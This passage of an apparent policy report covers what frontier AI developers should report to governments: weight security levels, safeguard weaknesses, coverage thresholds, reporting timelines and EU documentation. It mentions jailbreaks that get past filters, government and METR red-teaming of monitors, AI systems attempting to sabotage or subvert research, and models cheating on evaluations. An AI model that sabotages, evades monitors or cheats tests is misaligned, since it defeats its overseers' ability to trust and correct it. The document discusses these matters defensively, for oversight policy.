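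BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether US industry can support national defence, and this shaped its reasons for asking. It wanted to know how many companies were building such models so that it could decide whether to stimulate development. It wanted safety tests to judge which models the defence industry could use, and security details to judge which were safe enough to build into essential products. It also addressed misuse by asking for red-team results on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Some of these decisions are vague, but BIS gave a reason for each topic.

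Kolt and colleagues add two appendices to their three categories, one on cybersecurity and one on biosecurity, with 25 items in total. The cybersecurity items include every dataset and piece of hardware used in training, a full inventory of software components, known weaknesses in those components, and complete reports of any theft of weights. For biosecurity, a developer would list all the biology-related data in its training set and describe any methods it used to strengthen particular biological skills. It would also report how much the model improves on what people can do without AI.

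*FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms agreed in March 2025 to share with one another. The first, vulnerabilities, includes *jailbreaks* (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data. The second, threats, covers the people trying to break into or manipulate models, and their methods. The third, capabilities of concern, covers those that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking, acting autonomously, and helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

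| Fact | Kolt and colleagues | Commerce proposal | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contents of the training data | Yes, in detail | Not named | Only poisoned data |
| Site of the computing clusters | Yes | Yes, with total power | No |
| Who owns and holds the weights | Only after a leak | Yes | No |
| How the developer guards the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
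| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ways past the safeguards | Yes | Through red-team results | Yes |
| Who is attacking, and how | In passing | Not named | Yes |
| Incidents and near misses | Yes | Not named | Not a category |
| How customers use the model | Yes | Not named | No |
| Use of AI to build the next model | Not named | Not named | No |

The lists overlap most on dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and hacking. Any standard should include these, since they bear on urgent decisions and outsiders are the last to learn about them. The Forum leaves out training plans and the protection of weights, presumably because competitors don't want to share these with each other. Its list is the only one with a separate category for attackers, which would also be useful to a government. If three developers report being approached by the same fake recruiter, officials can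 recognize a campaign that each company would mistake for an isolated nuisance.

Kolt and colleagues' cybersecurity appendix seems to choose the wrong recipients for some items. It sends a list of training hardware only to government, but sends the results of penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in, to government, rival developers and outside experts. The hardware list is commercially sensitive, but the penetration test results would help a thief far more. The appendix chooses recipients based on the paper's broad categories, and applying the third question of the test to each item would have revealed the problem.

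The inventory of software components fails the test for a different reason. Officials would need it only if somebody found a serious flaw in a widely used component and they had to learn which developers had it, and they could ask for it that day. Until then nobody would read its thousands of lines, so Developer X should keep the inventory up to date but leave it out of its reports.

### How well the developer guards the weights

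"We take security seriously" gives an official nothing to act on, while a complete account of a company's defences would be a gift to a thief. The most widely used middle course comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
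- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- Level 5: those agencies' highest-priority operations.

RAND's rough budgets for these attackers put level 3 at about ten skilled people working for several months with up to $1 million, and level 5 at about a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion.

Developers and regulators have since applied this idea differently. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 tied its recommended security to RAND's levels, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. The EU's Code of Practice, published that July, requires developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic uses its own scale, and when it first applied the third tier in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated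 insiders from the attackers it aimed to stop. Two companies can therefore mean different things by "level 3", so a report has to name the attackers that the developer does not expect to stop.

A security level is also the developer's own prediction about a break-in that has not happened. A few specific facts make that prediction easier to judge. Developer X could report how many sites hold a copy of the weights, how many people could copy them without a second person's approval, when outsiders last tried to break in, how far they got, and when the company will close the gaps they found. If it claimed RAND's level 3 but reported that 60 employees could each copy the weights alone, an official would know to question the claim, because level 3 is supposed to stop insiders.

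These facts help governments decide whether to help companies improve their security. Belfield says that level 5 would require tighter access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff, and that companies may need support to reach it. He thinks companies should say publicly whether their security meets their own commitments, and should give governments the level and the measures behind it. Some companies have published their level anyway. This seems harmless at the higher levels, but a company that admits to level 1 invites theft.

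### Unpublished training methods

A new training method can matter to a government because of its effect, but an official at the Commerce Department could do very little with the details of how to carry it out. Almost all the harm from a leak comes from those details.

The most useful effect to report is the reduction in compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose Developer X finds a method that matches Model A's performance with a quarter of the compute. Model A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so an equally capable model would now take 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. A legislator deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know this, but not how the method works.

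The developer should state the scale at which it measured the efficiency gain and the test it used, because the figure is of little use without them. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of two model designs in which the newer one was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A gain measured in small experiments may therefore be a poor guide to the gain in a frontier run. The test matters because a method can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a modest score without raising the best score anyone can get.

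Some methods deserve a description as well as a number. If Developer X trained a model to reason in a form that people can't read, its staff would lose one of their main ways of noticing misbehaviour, and testers would have to plan around that. Methods that deliberately strengthen a model's biological skills also deserve a description, which Kolt and colleagues would send only to government. A sentence or two would usually be enough. The company can keep the details of its other methods in its files unless an official gives a specific reason to inspect them.

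### Safeguards and their known weaknesses

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices from the monitors and filters that catch particular violations. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, for example by training it on written principles, and describing them rarely shows anyone how to defeat them. But an attacker who knows what a filter detects can evade it. Developers can therefore publish a good deal about alignment practices and should be more careful with filters and monitors.

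Officials still need to know about weaknesses. A report of one should give them enough to settle a dispute like the one over Fable's safeguards, without containing the method itself. In general terms, this means:

- the kind of harm that the weakness opens up, and how far the model's help goes beyond what people can already get elsewhere;
- how much skill and time it took to find;
- whether it works reliably or only now and then;
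- whether it is likely to work on other companies' models;
- whether the developer has fixed it, and if not, what limits the damage in the meantime.

An invented entry might read: "Two outside testers needed 40 hours to find a method that gets detailed answers to most of our restricted biology questions. We have not fixed it. We have suspended 300 accounts' access to biology tools." An official could act on this right away, while a terrorist who stole it would learn that a method exists but not what it is. Even that could help a determined attacker, so the entry belongs in the government file.

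Sometimes a summary isn't enough. Charnock and colleagues describe how government testers in the United States and Britain worked with non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters and found jailbreaks, which the companies then used to strengthen the filters. A staff member at METR, an evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and also found new weaknesses. These testers needed far more information than a report could safely include, and they got it through direct access.

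Detection rates are a good compromise for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing a model to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and counting how often the monitors catch it. As with evaluation results, the overall percentage is safer to share than a breakdown. Because the model is told to misbehave, a catch rate of 95% measures how well the monitors work but not whether the model would attempt sabotage unprompted.

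### Using AI to build the next model

None of the three lists includes how much AI research is done by AI systems, though this may now be the fact governments most need. If AI systems do much of the research, new dangers could arrive faster than officials can prepare for them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments could miss emerging weapons and hacking threats until it was too late to defend against them. Observers disagree about how far this has gone, and the companies hold the evidence that could settle the dispute. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who see the start of a feedback loop and others who see people using better tools.

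California already requires large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what the summaries should include about how the company uses its models.

In October 2026, DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported a proposal on the subject by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The proposal came while a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was working out how the government should deal with developers. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force has 120 days from 4 October to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due at the start of February 2027.

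ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) had already set out a detailed disclosure scheme, which borrows from the reports that listed companies file with US securities regulators. Developers would file confidential reports regularly, plus an extra one soon after a major change. They would report figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own. Staff estimates of how much labour the AI saves would only supplement these figures. Each filing would also state what share of the AI's unsupervised output a person had examined, and whether the review met a test of meaningful oversight. The test requires that people have enough time and information to judge the output, and that they can, and do, step in before it is used.

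ARI is right to put countable figures first. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated that one internal model made them four times as productive on average. Chan and colleagues think surveys like this are worth running, but warn that workers may overrate a tool when it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests tracking the share of code written by AI, among other measures. This share is easy to count, but it stops being useful once AI writes nearly all the code, because it can barely rise any further even if people still choose every experiment.

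Chan and colleagues examine 14 measures and pick out four as promising for confidential reports to government:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run;
- how often AI systems have tried to subvert the company's research, and how seriously;
- how the company divides its computing power between activities;
- how much of its research spending goes on computing power instead of people.

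The spending ratio is the weakest of these measures on its own, because it also rises when a company buys more chips for a bigger training run. The count of subversion attempts can be misleadingly low, because a company with poor monitoring will report fewer. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together.

The share of changes that people examine is much more informative when reported with the number found to have serious defects. Suppose that in one quarter AI agents make 40,000 changes to the software that will train Developer X's next model. People examine 2,000 of them (5%) and find serious defects in 40 (2% of those examined). If they chose the 2,000 at random, about 760 of the 38,000 unexamined changes probably have serious defects too. If they picked the changes that looked riskiest, the true number is probably lower. Developer X should therefore report how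 its reviewers choose changes and how they examine them, since some companies may count a quick glance as a review.

These figures would change several decisions. CAISI could ask to test a model before the company uses it for internal research. Legislators could revise safety rules more often if the rules were falling behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that governments should prepare such measures in advance and activate them as the evidence comes in. That would require every company to define the figures in the same way.

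Most of this information belongs in the government file, because a leak would reveal a company's strategy and might set off the race that worries Charnock and colleagues. ARI would require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. That is sensible, because the public has a strong interest in knowing whether anyone is checking the AI systems' work, and rivals would gain little from that information.

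### Sorting the facts about Model A

The test gives these results for Model A, an invented model, after Developer X has released it. "Not reported" means that the company keeps a record of the fact and provides it if an official has a specific reason to ask.

| Fact | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train | Public | Shows which laws apply; no help to an attacker |
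| Overall results of its biology and hacking evaluations | Public | Customers and legislators need them; they show no one how to misuse the model |
| Topics on which its safeguards fail | Government only | Tells testers where to look, and would tell attackers the same |
| The flaw it found in water-treatment software | Government only, at once | Officials must warn the plants before an attacker finds it |
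| RAND level claimed for its weights, and attackers excluded | Government only; public if the developer chooses | Officials can offer help; a low level would attract thieves |
| The weights themselves | Not reported | No decision requires a copy, and a leak could not be undone |
| Planned dates of the next training run | Government only | CAISI can book its testers; rivals could change their own plans |
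| A method that cuts training compute to a quarter | Saving to government; recipe not reported | Legislators may need to lower the threshold; the recipe would help a foreign laboratory |
| Share of AI-written changes to the next model that people examine | Exact figure to government; rounded figure public | Shows whether oversight is keeping up; precise gaps could help a saboteur |
| Salaries of individual researchers | Not reported | No security decision turns on them, and they are private |

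Chan and colleagues mention researchers' salaries as a possible proxy for their performance, since a widening pay gap could mean that AI is making a few people enormously productive. Whether this is happening is an interesting research question, but no official would test a model, warn a utility or restrict an export because of the answer.

The training dates are the hardest to decide on. Belfield sees a public benefit in announcing them, because schools and job centres, as well as government testers, could then prepare. But a run might finish months late and produce a model nobody yet understands, so the benefit seems too small to justify revealing the schedule to rivals.

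The judgments in the table each cover a single fact, but facts become more dangerous in combination. An attacker who knew the site of the next training run, its dates and the unrepaired gaps in its security could plan a sabotage operation that would be impossible with only one of those facts. Developer X may therefore need to send some of these facts separately and to different offices. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only some parts of government should receive the details of dangerous capabilities.

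### The objection that long lists do more harm than good

Companies have objected to the work involved. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take up to fifteen companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calculated as about 333 hours each. The Chamber's members thought that was too low, because the reports would require many technical experts from different teams. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, at 500 dollars an hour Developer X would spend about 1.7 million dollars a year on reports, compared with roughly 1.3 billion on AI development. That expense is not a serious reason to shorten the list. A better reason is that reporting would take up the time of the few people who understand the safeguards, when they could be fixing them.

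The readers' time is even scarcer, because somebody in government must find the one paragraph about water treatment among everything else that came in that month. Charnock and colleagues also had to prioritise, and put four of their 15 disclosures about internal models first: how the models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards apply, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training software is reviewed by people. They chose these partly because companies would find them easy to provide. A government should add a fifth from the list, how long the models work without human direction, because it better indicates how far an accident could go before anyone noticed.

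A list can also be too short. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks as the bare minimum to report. A government that received only these facts would know that a dangerous model existed but not whether someone could steal it.

Trade secrets usually justify reporting a topic in less detail rather than omitting it. A company can tell the government how much compute a new method saves without describing the method, and can report the share of its computing power used by AI systems working unsupervised without naming any projects. Where no version is safe to send, as with the full design of a monitoring system, the standard can rely on inspection. Companies will reasonably ask who else in government can read what they send, and choosing the right facts to report won't resolve that concern.

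The most troubling objection to reporting comes from Kolt and colleagues, who warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, since a company that never looks for a dangerous ability has nothing to report. ARI responds that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. That helps with fines but not with embarrassment or lawsuits. A list of facts to report can do more if it includes the tests a developer did not run. If Developer X had to write "we did not test whether Model A can find flaws in industrial software", it could no longer avoid an uncomfortable disclosure by skipping the test.

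## Setting who must report, and at what points

A reporting law has to identify the companies it applies to before they have reported anything. Lawmakers have tried four tests, based on the developer's revenue, the developer's spending, the model's training compute and the model's capabilities. California's frontier AI law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains useful standards for judging them. It requires state officials who recommend changes to its definitions to consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

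### Four tests for coverage

Compute does best on the first of these standards, because a developer has to plan a training run's compute to book the chips. US laws that use this test generally set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. This right matters more when the threshold is low, because a low threshold is bound to cover some harmless models.

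SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other modification by the developer. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later added 3 × 10^25 would exceed the law's threshold at the second step. This blocks the simplest way around the law, which is to split one large run in two. The rule doesn't help when a small amount of extra training makes a model much more dangerous. Partly for this reason, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk".

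Revenue is easy to audit and shows which companies can afford the paperwork. SB 53 places most of its duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The bill originally set the threshold at 100 million dollars, but the legislature raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most duties apply only to companies that pass both the compute and revenue tests, and that few models had passed the compute test at the time, by outside estimates. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future.

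Development spending is a better sign of how seriously a company is pursuing frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines it with revenue. To count as "large", a developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending alone. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would cover companies whose spending over the past year came to $100 million or more, if they had also put at least $5 million into one model.

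Spending is harder to check than revenue. A company whose data centres both serve customers and train models has to decide how much of the electricity bill is "attributable" to AI development, and an outsider has little chance of noticing if the company picks a figure that suits it.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill both leave a gap for developers with no revenue. Suppose a laboratory spends 3 billion dollars of its investors' money, sells nothing and uses its models only to build better ones. If its affiliates have no revenue either, it isn't "large" under either text, so it doesn't have to submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use, even though all its use is internal. Dropping the revenue condition for developers that spend above a certain amount would close this gap.

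The fourth test, measured capability, is the most closely tied to the danger the law addresses. But someone has to run the test, usually after most of the training money has been spent, and a company that wants to avoid being covered has a reason to test its model badly. Capability therefore works best as a second criterion for coverage, for models that the compute test misses.

### Why thresholds on compute age

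LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a draft policy report, warns that more efficient training could make compute thresholds obsolete. It also mentions *distillation*, training a small model on a larger model's outputs, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability with far less compute.

Small efficiency gains can add up to the same result as a single large breakthrough. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a newcomer could build a model as capable as Developer X's Model A after one year without crossing the US reporting threshold or reporting anything.

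As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including some whose models are years behind the best. A fixed threshold can then cover many companies that aren't at the frontier, while still missing dangerous models trained with less compute.

The FRONTIER bill addresses only one of these problems. It would let an under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to set each threshold at a level that includes the developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. If those advances made a lower threshold necessary, however, the official could only ask Congress to lower it. The review every two years would also consider only whether an increase is warranted.

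The sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that no official could extend the law to them later. Congress could give much of that assurance by allowing reductions only after public notice and a delay, and the bill already delays increases by at least 180 days. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold as technology changes. In California, only the legislature can amend the threshold, and the Department of Technology will make annual recommendations starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

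### A classified test for hacking ability

Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their ability to attack computer systems, rather than on compute or money. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, tells several agencies to build a classified benchmark of that ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on cyber defence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

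Developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing or pre-approval requirement.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the final text cut the period from 90 days to 30 calendar days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes his view that the scheme is only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, not every new version. The order does not include that limit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined.

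The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to produce the details. That month Semafor reported that the White House had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish it. Politico's sources said it would focus on top-tier models from US developers. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

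De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that developers without security clearances may not know what the threshold is, even when their model crosses it.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Hickok accepts that an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Semafor's article argues that early access gives the government a head start in both hacking and defence, which it would want to keep private. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to score just under the threshold.

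These reasons justify hiding the test questions and the pass mark, but not the kind of ability that the scheme covers. De Mooy's comparison with export control is a good one because for decades the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered its rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. An equivalent rule for AI might cover models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help. An adversary would learn almost nothing from this rule, and an engineer at Developer X who read it would know to call the NSA.

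The length of the review is unclear too. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, De Mooy writes, nobody outside could tell when the review period had started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would settle some of these questions. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says that the bill would make NSA review compulsory for covered models, with 30 days for the evaluation and a possible 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, so developers would still have to wait to learn exactly how the law applied to them.

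### Before and during training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, and to share with their home governments, where appropriate, details they could not publish. Belfield argues that early notice keeps governments from first learning about a powerful model from a company's blog post. It also lets cyber agencies help protect the training run from spies and saboteurs.

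Belfield would also have the company state in advance which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Officials could later compare the plan with what happened. If Developer X promised outside testers eight weeks but gave them one, it would have to explain why. This adds little work because the company needs these plans anyway.

Under a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. A fixed quarterly date avoids disputes about when a plan is firm enough to report. But a company could decide on a run early in a quarter, start it a few weeks later and report it only after the quarter had ended. Requiring a separate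 notice 30 days before any such run begins would close this gap.

Neither SB 53 nor the July text of the FRONTIER bill contains such a duty. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, but it does not have to file anything that day. Under the FRONTIER bill, a large developer would need a current disclosure statement, renewed at least once a year, to develop a frontier model. The statement would name the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact, but officials would not learn from it that a training run was about to start.

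The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. If Model A's run took 150 days at a steady rate, it passed 10^25 on day 5 and 10^26 on day 50. The second trigger matters far more in practice, because Developer X knew before day 1 that the run would pass 10^25.

Regular progress reports during a training run would mostly confirm that nothing unusual had happened. Belfield stresses that training can bring surprises however carefully a company forecasts. A better rule would therefore require a report when the run departs from the forecast. For example, Developer X might have to report within a week if it raised the planned compute by more than a quarter, or if a mid-run test showed a dangerous ability it had not expected.

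### Internal use, release and later changes

SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that gives a model only to its own staff has not deployed it and does not have to issue a release report. Large developers instead tell the government about internal use in summaries they send every three months. These go to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53 and would go to the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER bill.

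California requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment during the period could argue that it had nothing to send. The bill would require a summary of "an assessment", which seems to oblige the company to make one. California also lets developers choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while under the bill they would need the under secretary's agreement.

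Three months is a long time between summaries if AI systems are doing much of a company's research. A model that goes into use the day after one summary might not appear in the government's files until the next. A quarterly summary could easily have come too late to warn anyone before the Hugging Face breach. Incident reports have much shorter deadlines, but they come after something has gone wrong.

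A one-page notice before a company first uses a model internally would help. Limiting it to models more capable than any the company already uses would keep the number of notices small. Representative Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER bill may partly meet this need. According to Lau and colleagues, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for using AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

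The rules are clearest for release. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Officials may therefore read about a model on the same day as its customers. The FRONTIER bill has the same timing, except that a developer releasing a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publication if it sent the report to the under secretary by the day of release.

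A substantial change to a released model requires a new report, but the meaning of "substantial" is uncertain. SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The FRONTIER bill describes a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. It gives the under secretary 180 days to write criteria. Those criteria should also cover extra training that makes a model better at something dangerous without changing how people access it, because the bill's wording does not clearly include this case.

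### Which rules apply to Developer X

Developer X, a fictional company, earned 2 billion dollars and spent 4 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. In the last calendar year it earned 900 million dollars. The table includes bills as if they had passed.

| Rule | Test and measuring period | Developer X or Model A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | 3 × 10^26; $900 million | Large frontier developer |
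| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk, if sold in the EU |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified measure of cyber capability | Unknown | Only the government can say; taking part is voluntary |
| FRONTIER bill, large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | $2 billion; $4 billion | Yes |
| FRONTIER bill, very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | $2 billion; $4 billion | No, on both counts |
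| Michigan HB 4668 | Spending of at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on one model | One-year figure not given | Almost certainly yes |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 | A run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | 3 × 10^26 | Yes, while the run was planned or under way |

Model A also exceeds the 10^26 threshold in the New York and Illinois laws, but Developer X would have to check whether it meets those states' company-size tests.

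It is easy to compare the wrong figure with a threshold. The 2 billion dollars does not show whether SB 53 applies, because a company could earn that much over three years and only 400 million in the last of them. The Michigan row also requires a figure for one year, but only the three-year total is known. Developer X would fall outside that bill's first condition only if it had spent more than 3.9 billion of its 4 billion dollars in the first two years.

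SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill also differ in when they test whether a developer is large. SB 53 uses revenue from the last completed calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue passes 500 million dollars in June doesn't become a large developer until the following January. The FRONTIER bill would repeat its test on the first day of every month and give newly qualifying companies at least 90 days to publish their frameworks and file their disclosure statements.

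### The calendar for Model A

Suppose that training took five months, that Developer X's engineers began to use Model A as soon as it ended, and that outsiders first got access four months later. If Developer X had met both SB 53's revenue test and the FRONTIER bill's test for large developers throughout, today's rules and the main proposals would have produced this calendar:

| Month | Event | Rules in force | Bills and the 2024 proposal |
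|---|---|---|---|
| –6 to 0 | Developer X plans the run | EU notice within two weeks of knowing that it will pass 10^25 | Commerce proposal: the next quarterly notice |
| 0 | Training starts | No US filing | FRONTIER: disclosure statement already on file |
| 5 | Internal use starts | No US filing | No filing |
| By 8 | Three-month summary | SB 53: to the Office of Emergency Services | FRONTIER: to the Commerce Department |
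| 8 | 30 days before trusted partners get access | Executive Order 14409: government access, if the model qualifies and the company agrees | American AI Security Act: NSA review, if its rules cover the model |
| 9 | First outside users | SB 53: public report | FRONTIER: public report |
| 12 | Customers can fine-tune Model A | SB 53: new public report, if the change is substantial | FRONTIER: the same |
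| Every 3 months | Internal use continues | SB 53: summary | FRONTIER: summary |
| Every year | Review | SB 53: the company reviews its framework | FRONTIER: framework review, renewed disclosure statement and outside audit |

Under current rules, Developer X would tell the European Commission about Model A before training began or soon after. It would not have to tell any US authority until its first internal-use summary, as much as eight months into the project. A notice 30 days before training and another before internal use would close the two gaps in the US reporting schedule, and Developer X could take most of the content from plans it had already written.

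## Writing the model record

Suppose Developer X has sent an official two documents about Model A. One gives the training compute as 2.5 × 10^26 operations and the other as 3.0 × 10^26. The training run may have used more compute than planned, someone may have corrected a mistake, or two teams may have counted differently. The official has to phone the company to find out why the figures differ, and may not know whom to ask.

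A *model record* prevents this kind of confusion. Each fact has its own field and a fixed unit, so an official can compare Developer X's figure with another company's. The record has a version number and a date. Important figures also have their own dates, because a record filed in October may contain a security test from March. Where a figure is uncertain, the company gives a range or explains how it made the estimate. One named person approves the contents and answers questions about them.

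The record also needs a log of what changed and why. An official who has read version 1.0 can then go straight to the changes in version 1.1, and a company can't drop an awkward result without saying so.

### The EU's documents

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. Its first section covers every such model, and its second adds requirements for models with systemic risk. The Annex mostly names topics, such as the model's architecture and the computing resources used to train it, without specifying how precise an entry must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) supplies that detail for the first section in a form that also covers Annex XII, which lists what developers must tell companies that build products on their models. The Commission says the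 Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* opens with a date and a version number. The developer then gives its legal name and the model's name, with evidence of the model's authenticity where available, such as a *hash*. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. Further fields cover release dates, architecture, size, inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses, training methods, data, compute and energy. Many have a recommended length, from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process.

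The Form's best idea is to give some readers more precise figures than others. The EU's AI Office gets a model's compute to at least two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. For Model A, the AI Office would see 3.0 × 10^26 and a national authority would see 10^26. Companies that build on the model would get no compute figure, and they would get the model's size only as a range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters (weights).

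Developers also have to explain how they measured or estimated compute and energy. If a developer can't estimate the energy because a supplier withheld information, it has to state what kind of information is missing. An official can follow up on that statement but not on a blank entry.

But the Form has no fields for capability evaluation results, no change log and no named person. Developers give their business customers the relevant parts without being asked, but they send the parts meant for authorities only when the AI Office requests them for a stated purpose. Officials may therefore never have read the Form for many models.

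Evaluation results belong in a second document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer writes one before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model and its uses, including any use in building or testing other models. It also sets out how the developer intends the model to behave, such as which requests it should refuse. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the research group GovAI, gives the example of a conflict between a user's instructions and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. If the report doesn't say what the model should do in that case, an official can't tell whether its response is a malfunction or what the developer intended.

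The developer next gives its reasons for going ahead. It then describes the results of its risk analysis and tests, its safeguards and their limits, the attackers its security is meant to stop, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It attaches available reports from outside evaluators and describes discoveries that matter beyond the one model, such as a technique that makes it easier to spread a training run over many sites.

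For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office receives at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must pick them at random, so it can't choose flattering ones. But if the model cheated in one transcript in ten, five random samples would miss the cheating 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever an important decision depends on the test.

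Developers send the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. A developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends its reasons for releasing the model. Developers update the report when those reasons no longer hold, and generally every six months for their most capable models. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog.

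The second section of Annex XI covers more detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, which developers keep for at least ten years and supply on request. Developers publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, which lets them publish very little.

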